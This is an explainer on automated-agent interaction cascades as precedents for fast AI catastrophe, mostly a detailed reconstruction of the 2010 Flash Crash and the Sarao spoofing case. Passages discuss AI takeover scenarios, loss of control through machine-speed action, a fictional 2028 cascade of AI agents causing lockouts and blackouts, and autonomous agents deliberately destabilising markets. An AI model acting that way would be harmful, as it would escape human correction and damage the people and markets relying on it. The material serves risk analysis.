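# Interaction cascades among automated trading and software agents as precedents for fast AI catastrophe

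## What is an interaction cascade, and why do AI researchers cite these four episodes?

An interaction cascade is a chain of automated actions in which one program's output triggers another's, producing a result no owner intended. Each program may work exactly as designed, so testing each one separately can miss the problem. For years, firms and volunteers have left trading, pricing and editing to software that reacts to other software, and some of the results have been strange or expensive. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now treat a few of these cases as small precedents for accidents with much more capable systems.

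Four episodes serve as the standard examples. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, leading US share indices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and recovered, all in less than half an hour. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost $460 million in 45 minutes because one of its programs kept sending orders to the stock market. In 2011 two Amazon sellers used programs that set each seller's price based on the other's, and the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, rose to $23.7 million. The fourth case comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots, programs that make routine edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) examined the bots' reverts, edits that undo an earlier edit, and reported many fights between bots. A replication, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), investigated whether those reverts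 were genuine conflicts.

### Loops, gain and goals

In a feedback loop, an effect returns as an input to the process that caused it. For example, when a microphone is near its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound, the amplifier enlarges it, the loudspeaker plays it into the room, and the microphone picks it up again. The loop gain is the factor by which a change grows or shrinks on each trip around the loop. After *n* trips with gain *g*, a change has *gⁿ* times its original size. Fifty trips make the sound about 117 times as strong if the gain is 1.1, but leave about 0.5% of it if the gain is 0.9. With a gain above 1, the change grows without limit in principle, but in a real room it grows only until the amplifier reaches its maximum output, and the audience hears a howl. Sound crosses a metre in about three thousandths of a second, so at that distance fifty trips take roughly 0.15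 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to turn down the volume.

A loop is positive if it enlarges the original change and negative if it shrinks it. The microphone and loudspeaker form a positive loop, which an engineer can control with a negative one, such as a circuit that lowers the volume as the sound gets louder. A positive loop can still settle. If a $1 fall in a share's price provokes enough selling to push it down another 50 cents, which provokes a further fall of 25 cents, and so on, the price stops falling after a total drop of $2. Each fall is half the previous one, so the gain is 0.5. For any gain *g* below 1, the total change is 1/(1 − *g*) times the first. A gain of 0.9 therefore multiplies a shock by ten, so a large fall does not prove that the gain exceeded 1.

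Some cascades contain no loop. One program may set off a second, the second a third, and the chain may end there. A runaway program is a separate case, in which a single faulty program keeps acting because it receives no instruction to stop, whether or not other programs react to it. Knight Capital's loss may have been such a case. The difference matters for prevention because the owner of a runaway program can in principle switch it off, while a cascade across several firms may have no single owner who can. That problem is central to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues' *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government of failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

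A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal and changes course when obstructed. A rough test is to block the system's usual route and see whether it finds another. A chess program passes within its game because it searches for a new line of play when the opponent spoils the old one. A program that multiplies a rival's price by a fixed number fails because it keeps multiplying even when nobody buys.

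Many authors use "agent" more loosely. Reid and colleagues define an AI agent by a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and they say that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation have such a loop. Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), also distinguish non-adaptive agents, whose strategies stay fixed while their actions and surroundings change, from adaptive agents, whose strategies change as they learn. The Amazon pricing programs were clearly non-adaptive. Some authors would call them agents, but they were not goal-directed agents in the sense defined above.

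### How an exchange matches orders

Two of the episodes took place in financial markets, and explaining them requires a few trading terms. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. Traders add to the book with limit orders, which set the worst price the trader will accept. A limit order to buy at $10 waits in the book until someone will sell at that price. A market order sets no price, so the exchange fills it immediately against the best offer in the book, then the next best, until the whole amount has traded.

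Suppose the buyers of some share have left these limit orders:

| Price the buyers offer | Shares they will take |
|---|---|
| $10.00 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 100 |
| $9.50 | 300 |

A market order to sell 50 shares trades at $10.00 and leaves the best price unchanged. A market order to sell 250 shares uses up the first two lines and part of the third, so its last shares sell at $9.50, 5 per cent lower. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, which here is about 200 shares. If the buyer at $9.99 cancels, liquidity halves, and an order to sell 150 shares now ends at $9.50. A market can thus become fragile because buyers withdraw, even if no new sellers arrive. If programs respond to a falling price by selling, or by cancelling their own offers to buy, they create a positive feedback loop through the order book.

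Market makers are traders who post limit orders to buy and, at a slightly higher price, limit orders to sell, and profit from the difference. A high-frequency trader (HFT) is a firm whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and keep their holdings small. Many HFTs act as market makers in normal conditions, but because they keep their holdings small, they cannot absorb a long run of selling and must soon sell what they have bought. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and programs interact, reports that high-frequency trading can improve liquidity and help prices reflect new information, but can also produce spikes and crashes.

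A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a set later date at a price agreed now. A future on a share index lets a trader bet on the whole market, or insure against a fall in it, with one transaction. The Flash Crash began in the E-mini, the electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The future and the underlying shares are worth nearly the same, so some traders profit by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Their trades keep the two prices close together, which also means that a fall in one market spreads to the other.

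### The inference

AI researchers cite these episodes because the programs did damage quickly without having damage as a goal. They were filling orders, setting prices or tidying pages. A fast AI catastrophe may therefore need no goal-directed agent, and precautions aimed only at a scheming or power-seeking system could miss the danger. *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?*, an answer on the public education site AISafety.info, argues that narrow, non-agentic systems can fail, mostly because people do not anticipate "safety-relevant decisions made too quickly to react", and uses the Flash Crash as its example.

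*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the fullest published version of the argument. It classifies harms that AI could do to a whole society by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they intended it. The first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers technology for which no one in particular is primarily responsible. Its real-world example is the Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and the US stock market lost over $1 trillion in minutes. Critch and Russell write that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, but that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and pervasive. The argument relies heavily on this last claim, because the crash itself was over the same afternoon.

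Owners might accept such a risk because of competition. Trading firms have to run programs that act much faster than the people who oversee them, or lose to firms that do, and the overseers then have little chance to react when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues think speed distinguishes flash crashes from other destructive feedback loops, such as those behind ecological disasters and some wars, and they expect more instability wherever fast-moving AI agents become common. They mention the Amazon book only in a footnote, as an amusing and harmless case, but *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a course that presented the book's price as an "algorithmic collision" and applied the idea to two self-driving cars that swerve to avoid each other and crash anyway.

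The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) opens with an invented disaster in July 2028 that suggests what a larger cascade might look like. A bug takes down a major internet provider. AI agents at the affected companies rent servers from other cloud firms, whose own agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock customers out. Companies switch to servers on their own premises, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. Every agent does what its owner wanted. The story isn't evidence, but it shows that the argument needs something beyond the historical cases. Systems would have to be linked in ways that today's emergency measures would not cut in time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, reports that real anomalies of this type have so far neither lasted long nor caused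 catastrophic losses.

The premise that no program sought the damage can also be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that none of the programs aimed to cause the damage, which is hard to dispute for any of the four episodes. The stronger reading is that none of them was a goal-directed agent of any kind. That is clear for the Amazon programs but less clear for trading programs, some of which may choose each order for its expected profit. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) applies the stronger reading to the Flash Crash, which it attributes to algorithms rather than AI agents. But the lesson it draws is that autonomous agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit a disturbed market, and might even cause instability on purpose. The crash can therefore support both the claim that catastrophe needs no goal-directed agent and the claim that such agents would make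 matters worse. The two claims are compatible, but only the first depends on the programs having been simple.

### Two meanings of "fast"

In writing about AI risk, "fast" sometimes means that AI itself improves suddenly and sometimes that an event runs its course quickly. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, use the word in the first way. They compare seven published stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals that people would reject come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables are enough to tell the seven apart:

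- speed, or whether AI capabilities jump within a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest;
- polarity, or whether a single AI system takes over or many do;
- alignment, or which unwanted goals the systems pursue and how they came to have them.

In a story about AI catastrophe, AI can improve quickly while the harm comes slowly, or the reverse. In "Flash economy", which Clarke and Martin class as fast, several AI systems become far more capable than people within months, but the harm takes years. The economy booms in the first year, people depend on the machine economy by the second, and the resources they need to survive run out only gradually. "What failure looks like, part 2", a story by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, counts as slow because AI improves step by step, but it can end in a "rapidly cascading series of automation failures", as a local shock disrupts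 one automated system after another.

Here "fast" describes how quickly an event unfolds. The important threshold is machine speed, at which events finish before a person can notice, understand and act. The two market episodes took minutes, while the book's price and the Wikipedia reverts moved more slowly. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" means existential risk) separates four kinds of speed: AI systems that act faster than the people they replace, faster development of new AI, faster invention of other technologies by AI, and the resulting faster change in society. Only the first comes close to machine speed. AI Impacts compares the problem to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance covered before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not help.

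The Flash Crash was fast only in the second sense. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore lists it as a precedent for gradual loss of control to AI, and gives a military coup as the precedent for sudden loss. The market collapsed in minutes, but the move to automated trading that made the collapse possible had taken years and required no leap in what the programs could do. Clarke and Martin do not cover this kind of event, since all seven of their stories involve highly agentic, generally capable systems. They consider takeover by non-agentic AI implausible, but leave open whether non-agentic systems could cause an existential catastrophe in some other way. The four episodes are relevant to that question.

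## What happened during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US shares, investigated the crash. Their staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and a final report on 30 September, both linked from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The final report's account of the E-mini drew partly on an early draft of *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010). These economists had the CFTC's confidential record of every E-mini trade, which gave the accounts on both sides and the time to the second but left out orders that never traded. They warned that other researchers would probably never be able to check their results. All times below are US Eastern time.

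### A nervous market

On 6 May, investors worried that Greece would default on its debts. The price of insurance against a default rose, and they moved money into safer assets. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) call the early trading a "significant, but not extraordinary, down day".

Falling prices earlier in the day had already used up many of the waiting offers to buy in the E-mini's order book, according to *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, lecture slides by Kyle, one of the economists. A large sale would therefore move the price further than on an ordinary afternoon.

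### 2:32 p.m.: the sell program

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, or about $54,500 when the index stands at 1,090. The company sold the futures to insure shares it owned, since the seller of an index future gains when the index drops. The staff report did not name the company, but an unnamed source told the Associated Press that it was Waddell & Reed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010).

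The order was deliberate. In May the CFTC and SEC reported no evidence of a typing error (a "fat finger"), hacking or terrorism, though they could not yet rule these out completely.

Selling 75,000 contracts at once would have collapsed the price, so the company used a program to divide the sale into small orders. Each minute, the program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no minimum price and no timetable. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume rose to 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400, even if the price had dropped sharply in between.

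Such a rule makes the program sell most when trading is heaviest, which is sensible if a busy market is also a liquid one. But volume counts only completed trades, not the offers to buy that remain in the book, and on 6 May volume soared while those offers disappeared.

The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year, but the CFTC and SEC found that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. According to Kyle, the sale was unusual because it was fast for its size.

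### The fall in the E-mini

The first buyers of the contracts the program sold included HFTs, other market makers, investors who wanted to hold E-minis for longer, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The HFTs and market makers had little room to take on more contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the 15,422 accounts that traded that day by trading volume and holdings, and classified 16 as HFTs and 179 as slower market makers. The 16 HFTs accounted for 29% of the day's volume, but their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts. With the market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000, less than a twelfth of what the fund company wanted to sell.

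The HFTs soon began to sell as well. Shortly before the market reached its low, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell considerably further as they did so. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the slower market makers held on to their contracts until trading paused.

Other investors were also selling heavily. Kirilenko and colleagues called accounts that ended the day having sold far more than they bought "Fundamental Sellers", a group that would include the fund company. Together these accounts often sold more than 5,000 contracts a minute during the fall, and between 10,000 and 20,000 a minute around the low. The fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45, or about 2,600 a minute. Investors who were accumulating E-minis bought far less than the Fundamental Sellers sold, and traders with shorter-term strategies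 bought most of the rest.

In the last seconds of the fall, the HFTs traded mainly with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The staff report called this "hot potato" volume because the programs bought contracts and resold them almost immediately.

The sell program's rule counted this hot-potato trading the same way as trades with investors who meant to keep what they bought. The hot-potato trading alone would have raised the program's target for the following minute by about 2,430 contracts (9% of 27,000). By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its depth at the start of the day, and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% since 2:32.

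At that moment a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, halted trading for five seconds. The CME calls it Stop Logic Functionality, after the stop-loss orders that it guards against. A stop-loss order becomes an order to sell when the price falls to a level that its owner has chosen. When many owners have chosen similar levels, one sale can trigger a second, which lowers the price enough to trigger a third. The circuit breaker halts trading if the latest price would set off a chain of these orders that moved the E-mini more than 6 index points, then a little over half a per cent.

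During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then held an auction to set a reopening price, as it does at the start of each day, and returned to continuous trading. Kirilenko and colleagues describe this procedure, which the exchange had already used for the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to rise, although the timing alone does not prove that the pause caused the recovery.

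### A model of volume-paced selling

Kyle argues that the surge in volume from hot-potato trading made the sell program sell faster, and so probably deepened the temporary fall in price. This would be a positive feedback loop in which the program sells, other programs re-trade what it sold, volume rises, and the program sells more.

A simple model shows how strong the loop could have been. It is an illustration, not a finding, since it depends on a number that the published evidence does not supply. Suppose that other traders re-trade each contract from the sell program *k* times within a minute, and that the program counts all volume, its own sales included. One extra contract sold then adds 1 + *k* contracts to that minute's volume. In the next minute the program sells 9% of the addition, so the loop gain is

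*g* = 0.09(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 4, the gain is 0.45. An extra 1,000 contracts sold in one minute lead to 450 in the next, about 200 in the one after that, and so on toward zero. The loop amplifies the original sale to a total of 1,000/(1 − 0.45), or about 1,800. The extra sales would grow from minute to minute only if the gain exceeded 1, which requires *k* to be greater than 1/0.09 − 1, or about 10.1.

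| Times each contract is re-traded (*k*) | Loop gain | Total sold per extra 1,000, if the loop runs indefinitely | Total sold within 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 100,000 | 12,200 |
| 11 | 1.08 | no limit | 21,500 |

The last column matters because the E-mini fell for only about thirteen minutes, and each pass through the loop takes one minute in the model. Over so few passes, a gain slightly above 1 has much the same effect as one slightly below it. The real program was also limited to selling 75,000 contracts.

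The figures for 6 May are not enough to calculate *k*. The ratio of 135 to 1 is how much the HFTs traded for each contract they kept, and their contracts came from many sellers. The program's share of the market doesn't determine *k* either, because it would be close to 9% whether the other 91% was re-trades or trades that would have happened anyway.

The model also leaves out price. In a deep market, 1,800 extra contracts might hardly matter, but on 6 May they would have exceeded all the buy orders remaining at 2:45:28. Falling prices could also trigger stop-loss orders and drive buyers away, creating more feedback loops with their own gains. So the market could have crashed even if the gain of the volume loop stayed well below 1.

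### How the fall reached the share market

Arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares. If the E-mini has dropped to 1,070 while share prices still put the index at 1,080, a trader can buy one E-mini and sell the same value of shares. When the two prices meet again, the trader gains 10 points, or $500, before costs. Buying the E-mini supports its price, and selling the shares pushes their prices down. Instead of selling hundreds of different shares, the trader can sell SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which is an investment fund whose own shares trade on an exchange. SPY tracks the S&P 500.

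In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their E-mini positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers took, a gap of roughly $1.6 billion. Short-term traders outside the HFT and market-maker groups absorbed most of it. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that these traders could hold so much because they were selling shares at the same time. But the same economists cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who argue that the arbitrage linking the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery.

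A second crisis followed in the share market. After 2:45 the E-mini was rising and SPY soon followed, but some individual shares and ETFs kept falling because their buyers had left. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were real and how much the firm stood to lose. The sudden fall triggered these pauses at many firms at about the same time. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller orders, and others stopped trading altogether. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, since a market maker that keeps buying during an unexplained collapse can lose a great deal of money, but it also removed that firm's offers to buy from the market.

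Differences between the exchanges may have made the shortage of buyers worse. Many US exchanges trade the same shares. When a price moved too quickly on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), that exchange slowed its trading to let new orders arrive, while the others kept trading normally and received some of the orders that might have waited at the NYSE. In the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange where almost all ETFs had their main listing. The rules allow this when an exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. In May, the CFTC and SEC listed both practices as possible reasons for the lack of buyers, but noted that some people thought the NYSE's slowdown had helped by drawing in new offers to buy.

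Stop-loss orders added to the selling. If a share falls from $40 to $36, a stop-loss set at $36 becomes a market order. If the best remaining offer to buy is at $34, the owner sells at that price, which activates every stop-loss between $36 and $34. According to the final report, many of these orders came from small investors, and they drove prices down further because so few buyers were left.

### Trades at one cent

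Some of those sales went through at absurd prices because of stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post without expecting anyone to trade at them. Market makers in shares often had to keep offers to buy and sell in the book. A firm that did not want to trade could meet the requirement by offering to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000. These placeholders had no effect as long as the book contained better prices.

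When the better prices disappeared, only placeholder quotes remained, and exchanges automatically matched market orders with them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40 earlier in the day, sold for one cent. Other trades took place at $100,000 a share, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The CFTC and SEC found that short sales accounted for about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. A short seller borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less, so one who sells at one cent can gain at most one cent a share. It is hard to believe that the sellers would have agreed to such a price if they had known it in advance.

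Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and ETFs took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. ETFs made up about 70% of the securities that fell that far. However, about 86% of all securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. Traders exchanged about 2 billion shares, worth $56 billion, in those twenty minutes, and FOW reports that more than 98% of them changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price.

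### Recovery and cancelled trades

The E-mini rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after its low, and by 3:08 p.m. it had regained nearly all its losses. Most shares were back at normal prices by then too.

The sell program kept selling during the first part of the recovery and finished at about 2:51. It had sold 35,000 contracts on the way down, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes, at roughly 7,000 a minute. That was more than two and a half times its average pace during the fall, yet the price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues find that other Fundamental Sellers were also still selling heavily at the start of the rebound. The low prices had attracted enough buyers that much faster selling no longer pushed the price down.

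After the market closed, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, cancelled share and ETF trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, says that nobody cancelled or disputed a trade in its share-index futures, whereas many share trades remained unsettled on 10 May.

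The 60% threshold protected only investors who had traded at the most extreme prices. If a share had traded at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $16 or less was void, but a sale at $17 stood, and the seller had no claim to the money lost even if the share returned to $40 within half an hour.

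## What caused the Flash Crash?

### A large sale in a thin market

The joint staff report of September 2010 attributed the crash to one large sale in a market short of buyers. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman 2010), a speech by an SEC official about the investigation, gives figures for the shortage. At the start of the day, the E-mini's order book held offers to buy about 100,000 contracts. By mid-afternoon it held fewer than 50,000, and at 2:40 p.m., eight minutes into the sale, only 15,000. Traders could not easily see this decline because the offers closest to the current price stayed steady for most of the day. The missing offers had been at lower prices, which a seller reaches only after using up the nearer offers.

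CME Group (2010) objected the next day. It described the order as a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume of 5.7 million. The order made up less than 9% of volume while it ran, and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund company made more than half of its sales while the price was rising.

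The first of these figures compares the order with the wrong quantity, because the day's volume included a great deal of hot-potato trading. In the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, the agency's chairman likened such trading to tennis, where a long rally still produces only one point. A large seller needs buyers who will keep what they buy. Kirilenko and colleagues found that between 2:32 and the low, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fund company's program sold about 35,000 in the same period, so without it long-term buying and selling would have nearly balanced, if everyone else had acted the same way. This comparison is rough, because some of those buyers came only after the price had dropped, but it shows how a sale can be a tiny share of volume and still supply most of the pressure on the price.

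The 5% figure may simply reflect the program's rule for setting its sales. It sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of the current minute's volume fell whenever trading sped up. If volume rises by 80% from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is 5% of the new.

CME's point about timing is harder to answer, because the program sold faster after 2:45 than before, yet the price rose. Berman conceded that the program's sales did not match all of the E-mini's movements, but argued that the order changed other traders' behavior after a delay of a few minutes. That is plausible, but an effect with no fixed delay would fit many price patterns. The recovery also suggests that the sale was dangerous only while buyers were scarce.

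Economists and data firms have disagreed about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that it never accepted existing offers to buy and only posted its own offers to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund company's trading records, found that half of the program's orders were market orders.

By the end of the fall, very little selling was enough to move the price. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), testimony by CME's chief executive to a committee of the two regulators, describes the last half-second before the pause. In that time, several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts, and the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or 1.2%. Stop-loss orders for about 400 contracts accounted for the last 6 points of the drop, which took five milliseconds.

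Market stress alone did not make a crash inevitable. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) compares 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when markets were also under stress and CME handled more messages than on any earlier day. Prices and trading rates followed a similar course on both days until the early afternoon, but in August trading stayed orderly. A single comparison cannot prove that the sale made the difference, particularly since the share exchanges had introduced new circuit breakers by August 2011. Still, Aldrich and colleagues conclude from the order book that the staff's explanation is sufficient.

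### Why the fast traders did not absorb the sale

Some critics thought HFTs had caused the crash by forcing the market down. In the 2017 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these firms traded differently on 6 May. They used the accounts' records for 3 to 5 May to identify the HFTs and the slower market makers, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the grouping. They then estimated how many contracts each group bought or sold, second by second, as the price moved.

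The smallest possible price change in the E-mini, called a tick, is 0.25 index points. Outside the crash, when the price fell by one tick within a second, HFTs sold about 31 contracts on average in that second, while market makers bought about 15. During the crash, HFTs sold about 33, which is statistically indistinguishable from 31, while market makers bought only about 1. Kirilenko and colleagues believe that market makers reacted later than usual, since changes in their responses over the following seconds roughly cancelled out.

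The HFT result is imprecise. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and the published margins of error allow anything from about 19 to 47 contracts per tick. The test also covers just 16 accounts in one futures market. Berman reported that in the share market a group of 17 HFTs did shift towards selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in line with other traders, and then traded much less.

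Even if the HFTs behaved normally, they could make a fall worse, because they tended to sell just before the price dropped. From 3 to 5 May, they accounted for about 34% of all sales that accepted the best existing offer to buy, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before that offer ran out and the price fell. Kirilenko and colleagues compare this to "sniping", in which a fast trader accepts a slower trader's offer before that trader can update it. In a liquid market new buyers soon replace the offer, but on 6 May few appeared.

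The HFTs also did not increase the amount they were willing to hold. They traded about 1.46 million contracts on 6 May, up from a daily average of 820,000 over the previous three days, but their combined holdings stayed within about 4,000 contracts on all four days. Other traders therefore had to buy most of the long-term sellers' surplus, and they would do so only at a lower price.

A model by Huang and Wang (2008), which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, explains why the limit is so low. Market makers pay to be in the market all the time, so they keep their capacity too small to absorb a rare surge of selling. Such a surge can then cause a crash without bad news about the companies whose shares fall. No program has to malfunction either, because the limits on the programs' holdings matter only when a great many contracts come up for sale at once.

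### A simulated crash

Aldrich and colleagues built a simple model to explore how the mix of traders affects the risk of a crash. It contains two high-frequency traders and a third agent that represents everyone else. The third agent acts at random, adding offers to the order book 60% of the time and trading the other 40%.

The HFTs follow a fixed rule. If the price has fallen by at least two ticks over the last two time steps, the HFT whose turn it is sells to every buyer at the best price and posts a new offer to buy one tick lower. This lowers the price further, so the rule applies again on the next HFT turn. The loop continues until the third agent happens to interrupt it with new offers or purchases. When the price rises, the HFTs do the reverse.

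The researchers ran 100 simulations for each setting, each representing about 17 minutes of trading. They counted a crash when the price moved 5% in either direction within a minute. They then repeated the simulations with the third agent's behaviour tilted 9% towards selling, to represent the fund company's program.

| Share of turns that go to ordinary traders | Runs with a crash, balanced market | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
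|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

Crashes became much more frequent as ordinary traders withdrew, and the extra selling added to the risk at every level in the table. These percentages are not forecasts, because even a balanced market in the model, with equal turns for both groups, crashes in more than half of all 17-minute runs, and real markets do not. The simulated HFTs also have no limit on their holdings, unlike real ones, and the researchers chose a rule that produces a chain reaction. The model shows that the staff's explanation is coherent but cannot establish that the real programs worked this way.

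### Broken links and late prices

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* focuses on the link between the E-mini and SPY, the fund that tracks the same index. If arbitrageurs stop trading between the two, the E-mini has to fall further to attract buyers in its own market. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown in this arbitrage to about 2:44:27, one minute before the low. The breakdown could therefore have steepened the end of the fall, but the E-mini had already been dropping sharply for at least two minutes.

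Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the breakdown occurred because the arbitrageurs had reached their own limits. These firms had bought E-minis and sold shares throughout the decline with no chance to reverse their positions, and they might not have been able to finance larger ones. A communications failure was not the cause, as the researchers found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey kept responding to E-mini prices in Chicago within 7 or 8 thousandths of a second until the pause. Once the recovery began, SPY traded above the E-mini for about three minutes, and the gap reached 5 index points or more.

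The fragmentation of trading across many exchanges may also have affected which funds fell furthest. Madhavan (2012), as summarised by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that trading was relatively fragmented in the ETFs that traded at placeholder prices.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) found that order flow was abnormally "toxic" in the hours before the crash, which could help to explain why buyers left. Economists call order flow toxic when market makers often lose money by trading with people who know more than they do. They estimated toxicity by dividing the day's trading into blocks of equal volume and measuring how one-sided each block was. For example, if sellers started the trades for 7,000 of a block's 10,000 contracts and buyers started the rest, the imbalance was 4,000 contracts, or 40%. But a fund that is hedging also produces one-sided trading, so the measure cannot distinguish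 it from a seller with secret information.

Aldrich and colleagues also found that late trade reports distorted the published prices of SPY. Off-exchange trades made up 18% of SPY's volume that day, and firms had 90 seconds to report them to the public price feed. From 2:42:45, some of these reports arrived later and later, so the feed jumped between current prices and higher ones from earlier in the decline. In 878 quarter-second intervals on 6 May, the highest and lowest reported prices of SPY differed by more than 50 cents. On the other 33 days they checked, this happened at most once a day. Trading programs might have stopped because they could not determine which price was current.

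The late reports probably did not start the crash. By 2:40, before the delay appeared, offers to buy the E-mini had already fallen 85% from their morning level. According to Berman, most firms that supplied liquidity to the share market also received prices directly from the exchanges, and said that delays in the public feeds had not been much of a problem. But they also said they had doubted their data during the crash. Berman gave the example of Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, apparently because nobody was confident enough to spend about $25 million on them at the first price. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the late reports contributed to this uncertainty or resulted from the rush of trading.

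### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, at the request of the United States, British authorities arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who worked from his parents' house in suburban London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to influence the price with no intention of trading. The charges covered several years, and the US government said his conduct on 6 May 2010 had contributed to the crash.

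Sarao used a program to place large sell orders in the E-mini a few ticks above the best price, where buyers were unlikely to reach them. It typically added 600 contracts at each of four price levels, or 2,400 in total. These orders made the order book show far more selling interest than really existed, which might lead other traders and programs to sell or lower their own offers. The CFTC alleged that his orders on 6 May were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million. It said that for a time they made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book and nearly equalled all the buy orders.

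CME had missed this, and in June 2010 Donohue said that its review had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. After the arrest, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is a strange description of the staff report, which traced the fall in share prices to a sale of futures.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. He had originally faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for no further prison time because he had helped them so much. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets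 Hollywood Ending* reports that he taught investigators how to spot manipulation in an order book, which led them to reprogram their detection software.

Sarao's guilty plea does not settle whether he helped cause the crash. His lawyers, Dechert (2020), describe the offence as placing orders to affect prices, and a trader can do that without causing a crash. Before the plea, Aldrich and colleagues wrote that Sarao might have broken the law but that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found a large excess of sell orders on 6 May, but only at some distance from the market price. Similar imbalances had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

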